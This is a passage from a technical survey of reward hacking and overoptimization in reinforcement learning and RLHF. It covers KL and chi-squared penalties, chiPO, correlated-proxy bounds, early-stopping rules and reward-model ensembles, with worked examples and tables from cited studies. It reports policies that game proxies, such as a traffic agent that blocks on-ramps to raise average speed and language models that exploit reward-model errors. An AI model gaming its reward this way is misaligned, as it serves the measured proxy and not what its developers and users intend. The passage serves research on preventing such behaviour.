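The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high score t, raise the total probability of all options that score above t to c/t, and scale down everything else in proportion. The favoured options score at least t each, so together they add about c or more to the expected proxy. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the probability of a score above t under π0. If scores are heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the divergence to zero while the gain stays at c or more.

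Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³. With c = 100 and t = 10⁶, the policy raises the probability of a score above t from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. This increases the expected proxy reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of 0.003.

True value barely changes on average if its own distribution is light-tailed. When V is normal under π0, the inequality behind the KL guarantee limits the change in its average to √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is 0.08 here. So almost all of the proxy gain is error. The result also applies to language models because a response's KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token.

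The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, so the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy and the KL divergence both grow, which could let true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the KL divergence, which also caps true value. They argue informally that a policy under such a cap might sacrifice quality to make its rare errors more extreme. If the penalized objective instead depends on the expected proxy only through a bounded function, every near-optimal policy has a KL divergence near zero, and so a true value near that of π0.

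### When a weaker penalty helps

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty does the opposite of harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as β goes to zero, provided that V has no upper limit. They argue from the median proxy score, but independence allows a shorter proof. The Gibbs policy multiplies π0 by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(C/β).

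Since C is independent of V, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The average true value is therefore the same as if the optimizer had maximized V itself with the same β. For example, if V is normal with variance 1, its average is 1/β above the base.

This argument holds only if the tails are thinner than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. If C has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of exp(C/β) is infinite when β ≤ 1, and no best policy exists.

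Without independence, selecting for high proxy scores can stop improving true value even when the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value and its errors have light tails. In one of the paper's examples, V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The very highest scores come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, so selecting for them stops improving true value. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. It is actually 1, because the highest scores come mostly from options near the top of that range, but the gain is bounded in either case.

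### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama sequences. Starling's scores on the random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier, but still consistent with light tails.

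They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it one time in a hundred would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the expected score by less than 0.03, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves a large rise in score at a small KL divergence.

These measurements are of scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, but it doesn't imply that the error is independent of true value. Gao and colleagues found that true value falls during optimization, which could not happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, since whatever inflates a response's score may also make the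 response worse. Other proxies may have heavier tails. Trading profits do, and clipping them to a fixed range would teach a trading system to ignore its largest gains and losses.

### The chi-squared bound

A different measure of distance tolerates heavier tails. The chi-squared divergence is the variance, under π0, of the ratio π(x)/π0(x). Writing χ² for this divergence, 1 + χ² is the average of the squared ratio under π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its factors, then gives

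Σ π(x)C(x) = Σ π0(x) · (π(x)/π0(x)) · C(x) ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(Σ π0(x)C(x)²).

The expected error under any policy is therefore at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under π0. In the running example with d worth −10, the error of 15 on d gives a root-mean-square error of 1.5.

| Policy | KL | χ² | Bound on expected error | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
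| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.63 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 1.19 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Maximizer | 4.61 | 99 | 15 | 15 |

The Gibbs policy is closer to π0 than the quantilizer is in KL divergence but much farther in chi-squared divergence, and only the Gibbs policy fails when d is bad. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which is only 3.6 for d, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, which is 35.

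Errors proportional to π(x)/π0(x) reach the bound, so a policy's worst-case true value over all errors with a root-mean-square size of ε under π0 is its expected proxy minus ε√(1 + χ²). The maximin policy maximizes this value. Above a cut-off proxy score, its ratio π(x)/π0(x) increases linearly with the proxy, whereas the Gibbs policy's ratio increases exponentially.

Chi-squared divergence also detects the policy that gained 100 at a KL divergence of 0.003, because that policy's chi-squared divergence is about ten billion. But this measure also fails when errors have infinite variance. If P(U > t) falls as 1/t^1.5, the same construction with t = 10¹² gains at least 100 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. The resulting policy makes the favoured options 100 million times as likely, which a quantilizer's cap on probability ratios would forbid.

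| What must be finite under π0 | Distance that then limits the expected error |
|---|---|
| Average of exp(C/β) for some β | KL divergence |
| Average of C² | Chi-squared divergence |
| Average of the absolute error | Largest ratio π(x)/π0(x) |

Each row assumes less about the error than the row above and requires a stricter measure of distance.

### Errors from limited preference data

The chi-squared bound suits learned reward models because it depends on their mean-square error under π0, and statistical theory gives an upper limit on that error. Suppose people compare n pairs of responses drawn from π0, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response depend on the difference in true reward. If the candidate reward models include the true reward, the fitted model's mean-square error on reward differences under π0 shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

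Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this to justify a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence. Let ε be the root-mean-square error and s = √(1 + χ²). The proxy can overstate a policy's value by at most about εs, while the penalty grows with s². Since

εs − βs² ≤ ε²/(4β)

for every s, the penalty eventually outweighs any possible overstatement. A KL penalty offers no such assurance because it can stay small while s grows.

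With a suitable β, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π′ by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is now the divergence of π′ from π0. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that the data cover well. Methods without this protection need data that cover every policy they might choose. But the constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee if preferences are not assumed to come from a single reward function.

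Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log z as a response's reward, where z = π(x)/π0(x), and χPO uses β(z + log z) instead. The z term comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the log z term comes from a KL penalty, which the derivation needs to keep every probability above zero. If rewards span a range R, the largest z under χPO is of order 1 + R/β, rather than exp(R/β) as in DPO. For R/β = 10, that is about 11 rather than 22,000.

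One of their examples shows the difference between the KL penalty and χPO. The base distribution puts probability 1/2 on a safe action worth 0.5 and most of the rest on a worthless action. Two other actions each have probability 1/(2n). One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data may include neither, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does and n = 100, the best KL-penalized policy (β ≈ 0.22) is worth about 0.08 less than always playing the safe action, and the best χPO policy (β ≈ 0.07) is worth about 0.02 less. With a KL penalty, a smaller β puts too much probability on the overrated action, and a larger β leaves too much on the common worthless one.

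They then trained a model with one billion parameters to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting (first row), the two methods are indistinguishable. Large gaps appear when the penalty is too weak or training is too long, partly because the same β regularizes χPO more strongly, keeping it much closer to π0. The experiment suggests that χPO suffers less from a badly chosen β, but doesn't show that it performs better when β is well chosen.

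### Proxies that correlate with true value

More data will not remove the error in a proxy that someone wrote by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy has a correlation of r > 0 with true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy may be wrong by any amount on those it never visits. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

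Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them Û and V̂. The difference Û − rV̂ then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to this difference gives

expected V̂ ≥ (1/r) · (expected Û − √(1 − r²) · √χ²).

The right-hand side is a penalized proxy, and any policy that raises it above zero is certain to beat the base policy. The penalty is weaker when the correlation is stronger, because the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.87 at r = 0.5 to 0.14 at r = 0.99.

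When d is worth −10, the correlation in the running example is only 0.12, but it is still useful. A policy that plays each action in proportion to π0(x)·U(x) gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.07. The bound guarantees an improvement of 0.09 over the base distribution, and the actual improvement is 0.19. In a single choice like this one, some policy always has a positive guarantee. This can fail when the policy cannot control which situations it encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive.

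In tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step may keep its action probabilities close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

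They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes, and an unpenalized policy learns to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flows freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
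| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the language model, each response is a single choice, so the two KL columns are identical. In the glucose task, nearly all of the gain comes from switching to occupancy measures, and replacing KL with chi-squared adds little. Chi-squared does much better than KL only in tomato watering. For all these figures, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who has only a proxy could not do.

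### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is valid but not tight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case over every reward with correlation r. One can write any such reward, after rescaling, as

V̂ = rÛ + √(1 − r²) · W,

where W has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with Û under the base policy. The adversary controls only W. If u is the policy's expected Û, the worst case is

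r·u − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²).

This differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' objective in two ways. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²), so it grows without limit as the correlation weakens. Subtracting u² also removes the penalty on movement that follows the proxy itself. In the running example, the policy proportional to π0(x)·U(x) moves away from π0 exactly in line with the proxy, so χ² = u² and the penalty is zero. The guaranteed improvement is then the full 0.19, the most any policy guarantees, so here a correlation alone justifies a lottery over b, c and d under maximin.

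Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five environments and compared them with policies trained using Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They rescaled all rewards so that the base policy scores 0.

| Environment | True reward, Laidlaw | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic control | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.31 million | −63 |
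| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method has the better worst case in every environment, but the worst case is what it optimizes. It does worse on the true reward in three environments. Part of its worst-case advantage may come from estimating the probability ratios more carefully. When Liu and colleagues gave Laidlaw and colleagues' method the same careful estimates, its worst case in tomato watering improved to −1.09, better than max-min.

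Every worst case in the table is also negative, while the base policy's is 0, so the base policy is better than any of these trained policies by the maximin criterion. The worst case became positive only when Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with no negative weights. It then reached 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic control. When they evaluated the same policies using the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

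The method also depends heavily on r. In traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the trained policy earned more true reward than the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest estimating r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour whose true reward has been measured. Rare errors can make this estimate unreliable, as they do for an estimate of the average of exp(C/β). In the running example, if the sample misses d, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the decision-maker plays d.

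## Early stopping in reinforcement learning

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions in space. The angle between them, like a correlation, summarizes the proxy's error in a single number. Assuming only that this angle is at most θ, they derive a rule for when to stop training that does not require observing the true reward.

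### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In the tasks they study, an agent moves among finitely many states and chooses among finitely many actions in each. Every policy has a discounted visit frequency for each pair of a state s and an action a:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t and the discount factor γ makes later visits count for less. These numbers turn a policy into a point in a space with one axis per pair. The policy's expected reward is Σ η(s, a)R(s, a), a linear function of that point.

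The points for all policies fill a convex polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. This is fewer than the number of state-action pairs because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. The best policy for a given reward corresponds to the point farthest in the reward's direction.

θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward after projecting both onto the polytope's dimensions, which removes any part of a reward that no policy can influence. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite orders at 180 degrees. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 90 degrees apart, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The angle belongs to a family of distances, and *STARC* (2023) proves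 that these distances bound worst-case regret from above and below.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves parallel to the proxy, so true reward also rises if θ is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it must turn and run along the face, and true reward may fall in the new direction. At each further face, the path turns farther from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a fall in true reward grows.

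A task with two states and two actions gives a two-dimensional polytope with up to four corners. Suppose the corners are (−3, −1), (3, 7), (7, 10) and (8, −2), and training starts at (0, 0). The proxy points straight up with magnitude 1, so height equals the proxy gain. The path rises to (0, 3), where it meets a face, then follows that face to the corner (3, 7) and the next face to (7, 10), the highest point. Suppose also that the true reward has magnitude 1 and leans 45 degrees either to the left or to the right of the proxy.

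| Point on the path | Proxy gain | Proxy gained per unit of distance on the way there | True gain, leaning left | True gain, leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 1.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| (3, 7) | 7 | 0.8 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| (7, 10) | 10 | 0.6 | 2.12 | 12.02 |

The left-leaning reward keeps rising after the first turn and falls after the second. The right-leaning reward makes the same angle with the proxy but rises throughout.

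### The stopping rule

A step lowers a reward exactly when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. If a step makes an angle α with the proxy, a true reward can lean the other way by up to θ, so its angle with the step can be as large as α + θ. The step can therefore lower some possible true reward if and only if α + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. Since the proxy gained per unit of distance is cos α times the proxy's magnitude, the decision-maker can check this condition from the proxy alone. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step would give

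proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × magnitude of the proxy.

With θ = 45 degrees, the threshold in the example is 0.71. The path's three legs gain 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 per unit of distance, so the rule stops before the third leg, at (3, 7). This rate never increases along a path of steepest ascent, because if a later leg were steeper than an earlier one, convexity would have let the path cut the corner and climb faster from the start. The theorem and its corollary state the inequality correctly, but the pseudocode in the preprint and in the conference version by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) reverses it and would continue only while the rate is below the threshold.

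Karwowski and colleagues state that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward on the path, over all rewards of a given magnitude within θ of the proxy. In the example, the worst case is the left-leaning reward, which does peak at (3, 7). The claim holds in two dimensions if one measures reward as a gain over the starting policy, because the path keeps turning the same way and the same reward remains the worst case. In three or more dimensions, the path can turn a different way at each face. The reward that the next step would reduce may then differ from the one that has gained least so far, so the worst case may still be rising when the rule stops the optimization. The rule therefore requires that no possible true reward ever falls, which is stricter than maximin.

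They also give an objective that is optimal over all policies, not just those on one path. Measured from the starting policy, it is

proxy gain − tan θ × magnitude of the proxy × sideways distance,

where the sideways distance is how far the policy has moved at right angles to the proxy. Any local maximum over the polytope is also a global one, so a search cannot get stuck. In the example this objective selects (3, 7) as well. If θ is 60 degrees, it selects (0, 3), which lies halfway between the corners (−3, −1) and (3, 7) and so requires randomizing. A limit on the angle can thus justify a lottery under maximin. Karwowski and colleagues measure from the origin of the visit-frequency space instead of the starting policy. This can change the selected policy, because maximin depends on where each reward has its zero.

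For a single choice with a uniform base distribution, the objective is the same as the exact worst case that Liu and colleagues derive for a correlated proxy, where cos θ is the correlation.

### What the rule costs

To estimate how often true reward falls as a proxy is optimized, Karwowski and colleagues generated four families of environments: grid worlds, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip over, tasks with random transitions, and trees. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, used the first as the true reward, and blended it with the second in different proportions to form ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3 per cent showed a rise in true reward followed by a fall. Proxies at larger angles to the true reward tended to have larger drops and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no detectable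 difference. The 19.3 per cent depends on this way of generating proxies, which differs from how people write them.

The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it used the actual angle between the two rewards, which a designer would not know. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The table shows the percentage of true reward lost by stopping early, for policies trained with an entropy bonus.

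| Environment | Mean loss (%) | Median loss (%) | Largest gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44 | 44 | 14 |
| Grid, rewards along a path | 41 | 36 | 62 |
| Grid, rewards at the end | 29 | 21 | 21 |
| Tree | 20 | 10 | 49 |
| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 | 43 |

Even where true reward did drop, stopping early often lost more of it than it saved. According to the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those runs, stopping produces a net gain only when the drop exceeds about a fifth of the range of true reward. In their follow-up tests on random tasks, the average drop was no more than about 3 per cent of that range. A decision-maker who cared about average true reward would therefore have done better by maximizing the proxy in these environments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the stopping rule for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

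They also prove an upper limit on the loss from stopping, equal to the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance from the start, for rewards of magnitude 1. If the path in the example stopped at (0, 3), the limit would be 12.7, and the actual loss under the right-leaning reward would be 9.9. The proof works only while the path runs parallel to the proxy, because after a turn the true reward may have risen by less than cos θ times the distance.

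### Finding a limit on the angle

If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection. With θ set to 30 degrees in the example, the threshold is 0.5, so the path runs all the way to (7, 10) and the left-leaning reward falls. Setting θ too large is safe but sacrifices possible gains. At 60 degrees the rule stops at (0, 3), where the right-leaning reward has gained 2.12 out of a possible 12.02. If a training method's rate of proxy gain fluctuates, the rule may also stop at a poor point, but the guarantee against a fall still holds.

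Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgement. A commenter on their Alignment Forum summary, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that the real problem is generalization rather than approximation. For example, when the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the bounty then bore no relation to what the British wanted.

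Even a small angle allows for failures of this kind. Suppose there are 10,000 state-action pairs, each with a proxy reward of 1 or −1. Changing one reward from 1 to −16 turns the vector by less than 10 degrees (before projection), so a rule with θ = 10 degrees allows for that error. The objection is stronger against the claim that θ can be known. The angle gives every pair equal weight, including unvisited ones, so bounding it requires some knowledge of rewards in situations that have not yet come up.

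The angle can differ greatly from measures based on π0. In the running example, when d is worth −10, the proxy still correlates positively with true value under π0, but the angle between the two rewards is 149 degrees because it gives actions a and d equal weight, although π0 rarely plays d. With an angle that large, no move towards the proxy is guaranteed to be safe.

The rule also needs visit frequencies. These can be computed exactly by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state-action pair, or estimated by running the policy, which takes many runs and gives noisy estimates. Karwowski and colleagues could not use exact steepest ascent even in their small environments, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so they applied the rule to a series of policies with progressively weaker regularization. Liu and colleagues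 avoid computing the frequencies by training a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and deriving the ratio of frequencies from its output.

### Low error, high regret

A limit on θ inferred from a learned reward's error on test data can be wrong. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

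The running example shows both results. The average error under π0 is only 0.15, yet a proxy maximizer plays d and does 12 worse than the best action, c. Each action has a probability of at least 0.01, so if the average error were at most 0.001, no action's error could exceed 0.1, and maximizing the proxy would lose at most 0.2. What counts as "sufficiently low" therefore depends on the probability of the rarest action that matters, and for a language model nearly every response has an extremely low probability.

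Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near π0. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why they remain under KL penalties. The relevant error is an average weighted by exp(U/β), and with β = 1 this gives the error on d 35 times the weight it has in the test data.

More data from π0 may not help either. Even with unlimited data, a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly learns only the best fit for the policy that produced its training data. That fit stops being the best one as training changes the policy, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy on standard benchmarks can mislead, because the benchmark responses may differ from those the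 current policy writes. In tests reported by *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much language models improved when trained with those reward models.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a moderate KL penalty made a reward model's accuracy a better guide to the regret of the resulting policy. But the same penalty also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy, and a strong penalty weakened the relationship between accuracy and regret again.

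### Stopping compared with a penalty

For one idealized training method, stopping early is equivalent to adding a KL penalty. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy at time t is exactly the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. This extends the equivalence from a single choice to tasks with many successive choices. During training, the slope of the divergence grows in proportion to time, so at time t the policy satisfies the optimality condition for that penalty.

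In this setting, a rule for when to stop is also a rule for choosing β, so any weakness of the penalty is also a weakness of early stopping. The divergence in Müller and Cayci's theorem compares action probabilities in each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues' negative result about such penalties also applies to stopping this method early. The choice of t is also delicate. The remaining shortfall in proxy reward shrinks exponentially with t, so stopping somewhat late may be almost the same as not stopping.

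Ordinary neural network training follows the idealized path only roughly, but the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested still acted much like early stopping. They set it to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments because the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty.

Stopping has a practical advantage because a developer can base the decision to stop on evidence that arrives during training, but usually fixes β in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training the language model Llama2-7B. On two sets of prompts, the resulting model beat one trained with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The paper attributes this to the penalty confining the policy to too small a region.

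The region near π0 may also not match the region where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to the region that the reward model's training data cover. With this restriction, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences beyond the point where a KL penalty had failed. Distance from π0 alone is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training.

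### Rules that measure true reward

Karwowski and colleagues' rule is meant to stop optimization before any possible true reward can fall. Later rules use measurements of true reward, or of something closer to it than the proxy, to find its peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n sampling and two variants of it, and proves that expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the strength at which further selection stops increasing true reward. HedgeTune needs measurements of true reward, but tuning one number takes far fewer of them than training a model on true reward would.

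*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for companies that train many models on shared computers. The rule ends a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeps the best version so far. In their simulation, 60 per cent of the reinforcement-learning runs peaked and then declined, and the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99 per cent of the declining runs and stopped 1.5 per cent of the improving ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5 per cent of the improving runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed more than half of the declining ones.

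The rule depends on frequent evaluation. It saved 24 per cent of the planned computation with evaluations after every 5 per cent of training, but less than 1 per cent with evaluations after every 30 per cent. The high detection rates are less informative than they look, because Zhang and colleagues built the rise and fall into the simulated runs. A held-out score is also a proxy, so the rule will miss a decline in anything that score doesn't measure.

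Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets a more accurate proxy whenever the rule would stop training, then continues with the new proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that the algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward if θ shrinks to zero. Retraining has not achieved this in practice so far. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and then the language model. Overoptimization declined from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was most robust, although it left less room for optimization.

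## Robust value and robust regret over sets of rewards

Retraining a reward model can correct its errors, but it does not show which scores are unreliable. Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty in each score, treat a set of rewards as possible, and optimize for the worst case in that set. The resulting policy depends on the shape of the set and on whether the worst case means the lowest value or the largest regret.

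### Replacing a score with a pessimistic one

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* treats the reward r of each answer as a random variable with a distribution p. Hansen and Sargent's adversary may alter p at a price of θ per unit of KL divergence, and the lowest total it can reach is the answer's effective reward,

−θ log(average under p of exp(−r/θ)),

which the decision-maker then optimizes in place of the proxy U. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/θ), which makes low rewards more likely. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this choice lowers the mean by σ²/θ and costs the adversary σ²/2θ. The effective reward is therefore

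μ − σ²/θ + σ²/2θ = μ − σ²/2θ.

In practice, p usually comes from an ensemble, which is several reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. All three are special cases of the effective reward. A very large θ gives the average, a θ near zero gives the minimum, and a normal distribution gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2θ).

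Suppose five reward models score action d from the running example. Four give it 5 and one gives it −10, so the average is 2 and the variance is 36.

| θ | Effective reward | Average minus variance/2θ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 5 | −2.86 | −1.60 |
| 1 | −8.39 | −16.00 |

At θ = 1 the variance formula gives −16, although no model gave d a score below −10. The paper points out this flaw but still recommends the variance formula for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71 per cent for five models.

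This kind of pessimism changes the scores but gives no reason to randomize, because without a KL penalty it is best to always play the action with the highest effective reward. Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker mixed c and d when θ was 5 and d had a 10% chance of being worth −10, because the adversary had to choose a single distribution over states. If the adversary can tilt each action's reward separately, d's effective reward is −0.34 and the decision-maker always plays c.

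### Why a Bayesian calculation can reward uncertainty

The same paper derives a second effective reward, which raises the score of uncertain answers. It starts from a method that treats the choice of a policy as a problem of inference. Suppose that an answer with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), and ask which answers are likely, given that they are optimal. With π0 as the prior, Bayes' rule gives each answer a probability proportional to π0(x) times the average of exp(r/β). This is the Gibbs policy for an effective reward of

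β log(average under p of exp(r/β)),

which equals μ + σ²/2β if p is normal. An uncertain answer scores higher than a certain one with the same mean because the exponential gives more weight to a possible gain than to an equally likely loss of the same size. With β = 1, action d scores 4.78, although its mean is 2 and one model in five considers it a disaster.

The bonus comes from the assumed likelihood, exp(r/β), not from Bayesian reasoning itself. If the likelihood rose linearly with r, its average would depend only on μ. The ordinary objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty also uses only each answer's mean reward. Moreover, the exponential can't be read literally as a probability when p is normal, because it exceeds 1 whenever r is positive. Uncertainty therefore justifies a bonus or penalty only if the decision-maker also has an attitude to risk or wants to guard against a wrong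 p.

### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of true value. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In one version they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. Under best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved on the average single model's final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

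Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic ensemble rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) to these rules stopped it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Shared errors are one likely reason for the shortfall. The minimum protects against an overrated answer only if at least one model does not overrate it. Coste and colleagues' five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, so they could easily make the same mistake. Neither the minimum nor the variance reveals a mistake that every model makes. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024)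 therefore estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

An uncertainty set can also cover all the answers to a prompt jointly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far rewards have to move to turn one distribution into another. Because only mean rewards affect expected value, the set reduces to a simple budget: the absolute errors C(x), added up over all answers, may total at most δ. (By contrast, Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, put such sets around the preference data, to guard against users whose preferences differ from those in the training data.)

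Robust value is the maximin criterion applied to this set. The adversary does most damage by spending the whole budget on the answer that the policy plays most often, so the policy's worst-case value is

expected proxy − δ × (largest probability in π).

Robust regret is minimax regret over the same set. A policy's worst-case regret is

δ + max over x of (U(x) − δπ(x)) − expected proxy.

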